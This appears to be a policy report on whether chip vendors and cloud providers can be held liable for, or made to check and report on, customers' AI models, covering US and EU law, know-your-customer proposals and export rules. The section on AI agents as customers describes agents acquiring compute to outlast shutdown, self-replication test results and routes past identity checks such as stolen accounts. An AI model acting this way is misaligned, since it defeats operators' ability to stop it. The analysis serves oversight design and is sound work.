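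For a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, the difficulty of switching suppliers is mostly the wait. In a shortage, it may have to stop serving some of its customers for months while it looks for machines. The supplier also loses less by enforcing its rules during a shortage, because another customer will take the capacity. SpaceX described this situation in June when it argued to the SEC that it could easily replace Anthropic. A supplier that wanted better safety tests or regular incident reports from a frontier developer would have its best chance of getting them when the developer asks for more chips.

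That chance may not last. *Anthropic要跑*, an article in the Chinese business publication 钛媒体, argues that Musk is buying chips much faster than he can use them and needs large tenants. It cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX has been Nvidia's biggest customer since the middle of 2026 and will take 20 to 40% of Nvidia's main AI server racks next year. If demand for AI is weaker than expected, SpaceX will have many idle machines, and a tenant like Anthropic could set its own conditions. Nvidia would also be poorly placed to press its biggest customer about its tenants.

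Small clouds could be even less able to refuse customers. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies whose only business is AI data centers, and predicted that most of the 200 or so small AI clouds would fail or merge. He competes with them, so he isn't a neutral source. But a small cloud with loan payments due and idle chips will be tempted to accept a customer that Amazon has just cut off, and to ask few questions.

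## Can suppliers be held liable for what customers' models do?

A small cloud provider with idle machines would ask more questions about a new customer if it could lose a lawsuit over that customer's chatbot. Such lawsuits are hard to win in the United States. If a fraudster uses rented machines to cheat a pensioner, the cloud provider has to pay only if a rule of secondary liability makes it legally responsible for the fraudster's act.

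American law has several such rules. A victim can also accuse the supplier of a wrong of its own, such as carelessness.

| Claim | What the victim must show about the supplier | Is knowledge of the misuse enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | It consciously took part by giving knowing and substantial help | No |
| Contributory copyright infringement | It intended its product or service to serve infringement | No |
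| Vicarious copyright infringement | It could supervise the infringer and profited directly | The victim doesn't need to prove knowledge |
| Negligence or a defective product | Its own carelessness or its own product caused the harm | No, but what it should have known can matter |

### Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding and abetting international terrorism. The family said the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its videos. In May 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

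The official summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) on Justia sets out the test. Someone must have committed a wrong, and the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in it and must have knowingly and substantially assisted it. The Court took this test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She wasn't there, but she had kept the books for his burglary business for years.

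Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. If the defendant merely failed to act, the victim needs strong evidence of both. The family met the first two parts of the test but not the third. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The family also couldn't identify any legal duty that required the companies to cut off customers after discovering that those customers used the service for illicit ends.

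The Court worried that a looser rule would make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of what they sell, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The decision interprets a single terrorism law. State courts can develop their own rules for fraud or injury, and Congress or a state could create the duty that the family couldn't identify. But the decision relies on general principles of American law, so a cloud provider would cite it in its defense.

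### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court reached a similar result for copyright on March 25, 2026, when it unanimously held that Cox Communications, an internet provider, was not liable for its subscribers' music piracy. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing pirated music. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings. Over two years, it terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury had originally awarded the labels $1 billion.

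As law professor Tyler Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no other substantial use. Knowing that particular customers infringe isn't enough. For more than 50 years, lower courts had held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

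Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting claims. In their view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a provider serves a customer it is substantially certain will infringe. Cox didn't know enough for that, because a notice identified a household's connection rather than the person using it, and some of Cox's customers were regional internet providers with thousands of users of their own. A cloud provider that rents machines to an independent model host knows just as little about the host's users.

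Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Someone who sells a video recorder never deals with the buyer again, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. The criticism applies even more strongly to a cloud provider whose machines run a fraudster's model every day.

The decision leaves vicarious liability open. A lower court had rejected Sony's vicarious liability claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A managed model service usually charges by the amount of text, so it earns a little from every infringing answer. That gives copyright owners a better argument than Sony had, although they would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers.

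### The three deployments

The furniture retailer's chatbot might advise a shopper to mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together, and a fraudster might use the open-weight model behind that chatbot to cheat a pensioner.

| | Own servers | Rented machines | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's help | Sold a general-purpose chip | Keeps the machines running | Runs the model that writes the message |
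| What it usually knows | Nothing about the use | Account and usage, but no messages | Can read messages, and may have flagged some |
| Pensioner's aiding-and-abetting claim | Almost hopeless | Weak, unless the provider knowingly helped the fraud | Possible if staff understood the fraud and carried on |
| Shopper's claim for carelessness or a defective product | Very weak | Weak | Strongest of the three, but largely untested |

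The shopper can hardly accuse anyone of aiding and abetting, because nobody meant to poison her. Her best claim would be against the retailer. She might also sue the provider of the managed service for negligence. The two Supreme Court decisions would help that provider less than they would help a chip vendor, because Twitter and Cox carried messages that other people had written, while the provider's own machines produced the dangerous sentence. A court could therefore treat the sentence as the provider's own conduct.

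A federal case in Florida came close to testing whether a supplier can be held liable. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Former Google engineers had founded Character.AI, and Garcia alleged that Google had supplied it with cloud computing and contributed to its technology. In May 2025 the judge allowed her to pursue claims against Google as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. Because Google's alleged role went well beyond renting out computers, the ruling only weakly supports a claim against an ordinary cloud provider.

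### Nvidia's download scripts

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a chip vendor can be liable for part of its software. Three authors accuse Nvidia of training its own models on pirated books. They also say the company gave customers scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset they say contained about 196,640 books.

In a brief filed after the Cox decision, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the download was an optional setting in a general framework for building AI models, and that the authors didn't allege it had marketed the framework for copying protected works. On May 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar nevertheless let the contributory infringement claim go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) summarizes the ruling:

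- The judge looked at the scripts rather than the whole framework. The authors alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, which would make them "tailored" to it.
- Nvidia plausibly knew about the infringement, because it had allegedly used The Pile itself before giving customers the scripts.
- Writing and distributing the code could count as encouragement. The authors didn't need to show any advertising.
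- The vicarious claim failed, though the authors could try again. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using the books. They also hadn't shown that access to The Pile attracted customers.

Nvidia could still win, because the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses.

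*Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judge let the authors expand their complaint on November 23, and that they filed the new version the next day. They now also accuse Nvidia of uploading pirated books to strangers while downloading them, and of sharing books with Adobe and two AI developers, Cohere and Imbue. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) notes that the authors have no direct knowledge that their own books were among those uploaded or shared. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, the judge will not hear arguments until August 26, 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

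The reasoning in copyright disputes over training data could matter for safety software, although those disputes aren't about downstream safety. A software package's lawful uses don't necessarily protect its vendor from liability for every tool inside it. Nvidia's attack scanner, garak, should carry fairly little legal risk because companies use it to test their own chatbots. A script that only removes a model's refusals would be riskier, although researchers have legitimate reasons to use one. A fraud victim would have to claim aiding and abetting, because the "tailored" test belongs to copyright law.

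Nvidia's lack of power over its customers helped it defeat the vicarious liability claim. A vendor that built a remote off switch into its chips would lose some of that protection, which gives vendors a reason not to build one.

### Europe's hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host (a company that stores information for its customers) isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly to remove or block the material once it finds out. A host can still be liable for damages if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. A precise, well-supported complaint can give it that knowledge. Article 8 prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. The exemption only limits liability, so a victim still needs a claim under national law.

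The Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. Renting out raw compute fits the exemption fairly well, because the customer supplies the model and everything else on the machine. A chip vendor stores nothing for its customers and doesn't need the exemption.

A managed model service is harder to classify because Article 6 covers information that the customer provides, but the cloud provider's model writes the answer. The provider could argue that it only processed the customer's request automatically. A victim could reply that the provider selected, ran and filtered the model, and so played too active a role to count as a host. European courts don't yet seem to have settled the question.

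### When a cloud becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", the companies that develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. Google is the provider of Gemini, but renting computing hardware to a customer doesn't make it the provider of that customer's model.

A cloud company can take on a provider's duties for somebody else's AI system by putting its own name on a high-risk one, substantially changing a high-risk one, or giving an ordinary one a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The same rules apply to the retailer. Its chatbot probably isn't high-risk when it answers questions about orders, but it would be if the retailer used it to decide which shoppers could buy a sofa on credit.

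Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilization would perform that many operations in under ten days, while the retailer's eight chips would need about 33 years. Ordinary fine-tuning will therefore almost never make a customer or its cloud a provider.

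A supplier can have duties without becoming a provider. Article 25 requires companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A cloud company that supplies a managed model would probably be covered, but it is less clear whether one that only rents out a bare machine would be. The rule exempts free open-source tools, so it would not apply to much of Nvidia's safety software.

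The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software and components, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A faulty safety filter might be such a component. A rented server that ran a retailer's software correctly would not be defective just because the software gave bad advice.

### Whom the American AI laws bind

The state laws on frontier AI regulate developers. California's SB 53 covers developers that pass a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers.

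| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar, but with reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with annual independent audits of developers from 2028 |
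| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | A new regulator and model evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers |

None of the three state laws makes a company responsible for a customer's model just for selling the chips or renting out the machines. Google has to comply with California's law as the developer of Gemini, and Nvidia would have to if one of its own models passed the threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check some customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Both the retailer and a small fraudster fall far below these thresholds.

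As the AI policy publication Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the federal proposals follow the same pattern. Their main duties concern developers and their models, and none seems to create a general safety duty for compute suppliers. The proposals would still affect suppliers, because all three would let the government block a dangerous model, and a cloud that hosted it would presumably have to withdraw it, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

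The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on liability by making developers pay when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Victims would then have less reason to sue the cloud provider, at least when the developer can afford to pay damages. The Act would do little for someone harmed by an open-weight model whose developer is small or abroad.

### Should the law make suppliers pay?

The best argument for liability is that a supplier can sometimes prevent a large harm at little cost. Suppose a bank sends a cloud provider good evidence that a customer of the provider's managed model service is running a scam that earns $20,000 a month. An employee who costs $40 an hour can check the account in half an hour, for $20. Even if only one such complaint in 100 were correct, the provider would spend $2,000 to stop a scam that earns ten times that in its first month. The scammer may be anonymous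 or in another country, while the provider is easy to find and can afford to pay damages. At present the victims bear the loss, so the provider has little financial reason to investigate.

The argument is much weaker when the supplier doesn't have specific evidence. Suppose a cloud provider earns $240 a year from the retailer and faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $5 million judgment over the retailer's chatbot. The provider's expected loss is $500 a year, so it would do better to refuse the retailer, even if the chatbot saves the retailer many times that amount. The provider could raise its price instead, and some customers would pay. But a charity that answers medical or legal questions might lose its cloud service, because its subject looks risky and it has little money.

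Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), a classic legal article, argues that holding third parties liable for failing to prevent wrongdoing works only if they can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and reliably stop it, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. A cloud provider that runs a closed model comes closest to meeting both conditions, since it can read the messages and customers can't take the weights elsewhere. A company that rents out raw machines is poorly placed to detect or stop misconduct, and a chip vendor is even worse placed.

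A duty to act on specific, credible complaints therefore looks much better than general liability for whatever customers do. It would still need safeguards against false complaints, because a competitor could report the retailer's chatbot in the hope that a cloud provider worried about liability would switch it off.

### Does monitoring increase the risk of being sued?

A supplier that looks for misuse may find some, and can then no longer claim ignorance. American courts created this problem for early online services. In 1991 a court ruled that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory publication because it hadn't reviewed the material. In 1995 another court held Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people write and for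 removing material in good faith. Section 230 may not protect a managed service from claims over text that its own model generates.

Recent copyright cases have gone better for companies that tried to stop infringement. The Supreme Court counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations in its favor, although Cox had been lenient. Six days later, a California court let a photographer's copyright claims against Twitter go ahead. Twitter had allegedly ignored more than 100 of the photographer's notices. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit read the two cases as putting a company with an active compliance program in a better position than one that did nothing.

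In Taamneh, the Court mentioned that there was no reason to think the companies had carefully screened material before users uploaded it. A managed service with a filter does screen messages, so a victim could use that remark to argue that the service approved whatever got through. That argument should usually fail, because failing to catch a message is very different from consciously joining a fraud.

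A company can also become liable by offering protection and then providing it carelessly. Under a common American rule, this can happen if its carelessness increases the danger or if people rely on the protection. If a cloud provider told the retailer that its filter would catch dangerous advice, the retailer might not hire anyone to check the answers. The retailer's contract limits what it can recover from the cloud provider, but that limit may not apply to an injured shopper who never signed the contract.

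European law deals with the problem more directly. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with due care. But it must act on any illegal material it finds.

The greatest risk comes from collecting warnings that nobody reads. Even if most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, a victim's lawyer could find an unread one that correctly warned of the harm. A cautious legal department might respond by deleting flags quickly, which would also destroy the evidence needed to spot abuse across many requests. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to delete flags by treating a service as knowing about flagged activity only after a person has reviewed the flag, as long as the service reviews serious flags within a fixed time.

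## Should clouds have to check and report on their AI customers?

Governments could tell cloud providers in advance which customers to check, what to record, and when to report or disconnect someone, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act against illicit transfers, and airlines have to check who their passengers are and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to have similar duties for the most advanced AI.

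### Four roles for a cloud provider

| Role | What the provider would do | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the models, data and machines it hosts | Physical security and cybersecurity that match the value of the model | Preventing the theft of a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Keep selected information about who uses how much computing power | Billing and usage records tied to a real person or company | Tracing an attack to an account afterwards |
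| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some facts about what they run | Identity documents, usage data, perhaps attestation | Confirming that a model has the license it needs |
| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off customers that break the rules | A clear definition of a violation and a set response | Refusing to run an unlicensed model |

Security is the least controversial role, because providers already have business reasons to protect their customers. Data centers that hold American health records or defense data must meet legal standards, and Heim and colleagues think hosts of frontier models could face similar ones. A minimum standard would also help small customers. If it required AI clouds to fix the kind of faults that Nanos and colleagues found, it would protect the furniture retailer's chatbot without anyone having to read the chatbot's messages.

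Record keeping mostly uses data that providers already hold. Heim and colleagues distinguish it from reporting. In many cases, providers would keep the records and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant. They would report on their own initiative only in special cases, such as a very large training run.

US state laws on frontier AI don't require a license to run a model, so a cloud provider can't check for one. The proposed MONITOR Act would give providers something to check by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Until such a law passes, a provider can find out who its customer is but has no official list of permitted or prohibited models.

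Heim and colleagues would require these checks and reports only for frontier AI, where a single workload costs tens of millions of dollars or more. They would include companies that use their own data centers, so the rules would cover Google's internal use. The rules would not cover the retailer or a fraudster who rents eight chips.

### Checking who the customer is

In 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to change this with a version of the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that banks carry out:

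1. The government and the industry agree on a threshold, measured in total operations, and revise it as training methods improve.
2. Providers collect information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud and keep records.
3. They report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse those the government has barred.
4. A team in the Commerce Department runs the scheme, while the United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules.

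Egan and Heim think cloud access is easier to control than chips. A government can't recall a chip once it has been exported or control what the new owner does with it, whereas a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and stop the service at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they expected to take business away from American cloud providers and encourage China to build its own supply.

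An identity check reveals little about what a customer intends, and a fraudster can pass one by registering a company or paying somebody else to open the account. The check is more useful after a customer misuses the service. It helps the cloud recognize at least some offenders who could otherwise open a new account within an hour using a different email address, and it gives the police a name to start from.

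Egan and Heim designed their scheme for companies that train models and left out inference. They suggest that oversight of computing power for deployment could come later, citing work by O'Brien, Ee and Williams.

### Stopping a model already in use

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe what a developer can do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people send requests, remove or filter some of the model's abilities, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. They recommend that developers prepare by keeping control over access, setting up a dedicated team, and agreeing with business customers beforehand that they may take such measures.

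The retailer would benefit from that last recommendation, because if it knew its model might become unavailable at short notice, it could keep a simpler chatbot ready. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such preparation when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026.

A managed model service can apply all of these tools for a developer, while a company that just rents out machines can only block the customer or shut the machines down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open-weight models because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions on a downloaded copy. A cloud provider can still shut down one customer's copy of such a model, which is probably the best argument for giving clouds any role.

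### What governments have tried

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, made the first serious American attempt to require such checks and reports. It proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses.

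The draft listed social engineering, denial-of-service attacks and misinformation as examples of malicious activity. People use finished models for all of these, but the draft required clouds to report only training. A foreign fraudster who downloaded an open-weight model and rented machines to run it would have had to show identification, but the cloud would not have had to report the activity.

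The proposal was meant to carry out two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The other order, from Trump's first term, supports the identity checks, so a government could revive that half. BIS does not appear to have finalized either half.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. It applied to operators of very large computing clusters, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations and about 50,000 with 8-bit ones. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

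- establish the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run its models.

The shutdown duty is the most interesting for downstream safety because it covered models in use, but it applied only to customers big enough to train a frontier model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous.

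Since then the United States has regulated cloud customers mainly through export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Previously, BIS's default had been to refuse such sales. The company that receives the chips must run rigorous customer checks to keep barred parties from using them remotely. Applicants must also give BIS a list of remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

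A Chinese cloud that wants American chips has to check its customers partly on behalf of the American government. It has little reason to do this well, and American officials would have trouble inspecting its work. But the condition gives BIS grounds to refuse the next shipment if it learns that the cloud ignored its promises.

A more direct approach is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology as it controls physical exports. This would remove a long-standing doubt about whether export rules cover cloud computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power through a cloud was not subject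 to its export rules. A Chinese company that couldn't legally import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS mostly closed that route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

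The rule also covers chips already installed. BIS (2026) issued guidance in May that let legitimate data center operators continue what they were doing. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold now have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat of restrictions gives clouds that want Nvidia's next generation of chips a strong reason to comply.

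The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip then runs twice as fast. The rating is also consistent with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, whose *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says the H100 exceeds export thresholds by almost ten times. The lowest of those thresholds is 1,600 units. It would take fewer of the newer chips to reach the allowance, about 330 in the case of Nvidia's B200.

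The threshold is fairly strict for training, but a customer can run a lot of inference without reaching it. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a quarter of the training compute above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. If a model needs 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, the same chips could in theory generate about 3,000 answers a second. Real services run less efficiently, but even a tenth of that rate would be 26 million answers a day. The retailer's eight chips amount to about 1% of the threshold.

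The rule is about who the customer is. Data centers and exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). They don't have to ask whether a customer's model refuses dangerous requests, has been tested, or has caused an accident.

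Suppose a Chinese museum rents 1,000 H100s in Brazil to translate its catalogs, and a Canadian company rents 1,000 in the same building to sell access to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The data center would need a license to serve the museum, but the rule's customer test would not flag the Canadian company's model. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media, which is the closest the rule comes to considering use. But that exemption is based on the type of business, and recommendation systems can also be harmful.

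BIS could add safety conditions to individual licenses, but the rule's stated purpose doesn't suggest that it plans to. Stan also reports a second license requirement, which again concerns ownership and location. It covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports with the government.

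| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Which customers | Does it cover inference? | Does it ask how safe the model is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Apparently never final | Foreign | Identity checks only | It asked about dangerous abilities |
| SB 1047's cluster duties | Vetoed in 2024 | Any able to train a frontier model | Only the shutdown duty | Not the cluster operator |
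| January 2026 export rule | Final rule | Remote users of chips sold to China | Yes | No |
| November 2026 export rule | In force | Those based in embargoed places, above about 760 H100s | Yes | No |

The November rule shows that a government can make cloud providers around the world investigate their customers within months. If a future law required a safety check, they could use the same staff and some of the same records.

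### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent would need a computer to keep running after its operator tried to stop it. Egan and Heim considered this scenario in 2023 and recommended making sure that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system can't acquire machines by itself.

In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on 20 groups of tasks related to copying themselves, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task. The models could start machines at cloud providers but had difficulty passing identity checks. By December 2025, the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Those tests included simplified versions of the identity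 checks that financial services use. The institute still thought a real attempt would probably fail.

The results are at least a year old, and current models are considerably stronger, so a check that stopped agents in early 2025 may not stop them now. The tests also measured what agents can do when told to, so the results are little evidence of how often agents would try on their own.

A threshold meant for frontier developers would not catch an agent that only needs to run one copy of an open-weight model, because a single rented machine is enough for that. Clouds would have to check everybody who rents an AI chip, including the retailer. Even then, the agent could use a stolen account, an account that its owner lets it use for ordinary work, or chips it already has access to, as Alibaba's mining agent did. Clouds therefore also need to watch for odd behavior in accounts that have passed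 every check.

### Privacy and the Constitution

Customers have good reasons to object if a cloud must report on them. A drug company may want to hide how much computing power it is using before it announces a product. Inspecting a small clinic's chatbot could expose patients' records. If a cloud collects customers' passports, thieves could steal that data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that foreign governments may avoid American clouds that have to report to the US government.

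In the United States, some objections could also succeed in court. Lu argues that the outcome depends on what the government demands:

| What the cloud must provide | Likely constitutional problem, in Lu's view |
|---|---|
| Chip use, training time and similar figures | Small, since the customer already shares these with the cloud |
| Encrypted data or messages | Serious, since the customer has taken steps to keep them private |
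| An opinion on whether a model is dangerous | Possible compelled speech, especially if the task is burdensome |
| A tool that breaks its own encryption | Probably compelled speech |

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, normally restricts only the government. But if a cloud provider searches a customer's files solely because the government requires it, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent. This is less likely if the provider has its own reason to search, such as preventing fraud. According to Lu, terms of service may not count as the customer's consent unless they are clear and specific about the search.

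Lu's other main argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Lu treats code as speech, so an order to write a decryption tool would force the cloud provider to speak. This argument is less certain. Apple made a similar one in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI withdrew its request before the court ruled on the argument.

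Under the January 2024 proposal, clouds would have had to flag models that *could* help with malicious activity, but it didn't specify who would decide that or how. A cloud can't tell this from a bill for chip-hours, so it might have had to guess or examine the customer's data, which Lu thinks the Constitution may forbid. A rule limited to foreign customers is easier to defend, because foreigners outside the United States generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment.

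Governments can avoid most of these problems by asking only for identities and usage figures, but the figures that are safest to demand are almost no help in telling whether a deployed model is harming people. To learn about harm, governments could copy the American rules on child sexual abuse material, which require companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A managed model service that already screens messages for its own reasons could likewise be required to report serious crimes that its staff have confirmed.

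### Cost and false alarms

Cloud providers can easily afford to check their biggest customers. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, a customer renting 760 H100s pays about $1.6 million a month, far more than a $5,000 investigation would cost. But a $60 identity check would use up three months of profit from a retailer that brings its provider $20 a month. Automated checks cost much less, though they are also the ones a capable agent or a fraudster with a stolen passport is most likely to pass.

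Lost business could cost clouds far more than the checks themselves. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule. The figure is second-hand, and much of it may be business that the rule was meant to prevent. It is a poor guide to the cost of a safety check, since most customers would pass one and keep their machines.

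Banks' experience suggests that a reporting requirement could produce many false alarms. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports when in doubt. Cloud providers, which have less experience with such reporting, would probably do the same. If regulators received thousands of reports about busy chatbots, they might miss a report about a stolen frontier model.

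A short list of events that a cloud must report would help, with a person reviewing each case before the cloud reports it. For example, a cloud might have to report a confirmed theft of model weights or a customer's false identity, but not an unusual pattern of chip use by itself. Customers should be able to see and correct reports about them, unless warning them would help a criminal escape.

### Splitting work, and the problem of inference

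A customer who wants to stay below a threshold can divide its work among several clouds. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to prevent this, and recommend official guidance on how they can share information without breaking antitrust law. If every cloud reported large customers to the same regulator, the regulator could add up each customer's totals, provided the customer used the same name everywhere. Ownership checks would help find companies that belong to the same person.

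Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule adds together "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. This should stop one operator from dividing a large system into smaller ones on paper, but it may not stop a customer from renting from several unrelated operators.

Splitting work across clouds seriously hampers training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and ordinary internet connections are slow. Inference is much easier to split, because each copy of a model can answer its own customers without contacting the others. A company that needs 3,000 H100s for a chatbot could rent 750 from each of four unrelated clouds, keeping each rental just below the November threshold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may do more of their training at home and run inference abroad.

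Lowering the threshold would catch more of these deployments, but also many harmless customers. No threshold could separate the fraudster from the retailer, because both rent eight chips. The fraudster would stand out only if somebody, such as a victim's bank, complained. A cloud that had checked its customers' identities at the start could then act on the complaint without having read any messages beforehand or reported the retailer.

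## Should chips themselves enforce limits?

Checks on customers work only when somebody rents out the machine. If a fraudster owns the server, no cloud provider can act on a victim's complaint, and Nvidia has no way to stop a chip that runs offline. Some researchers and lawmakers want to fill this gap by building controls into the chips themselves. The least intrusive proposal would make a chip report roughly where it is. More intrusive ones would make it stop working without a valid license, restrict which other chips it can work with, or make it prove to an outsider what it computed.

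| Proposal | What the chip would do | Effect on where chips go | Effect on the safety of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Answer signals from trusted servers | Helps to find smuggled chips | Almost none |
| Renewable license | Slow down or stop when the license expires | Makes smuggled chips useless once it expires | Could stop a known offender's server |
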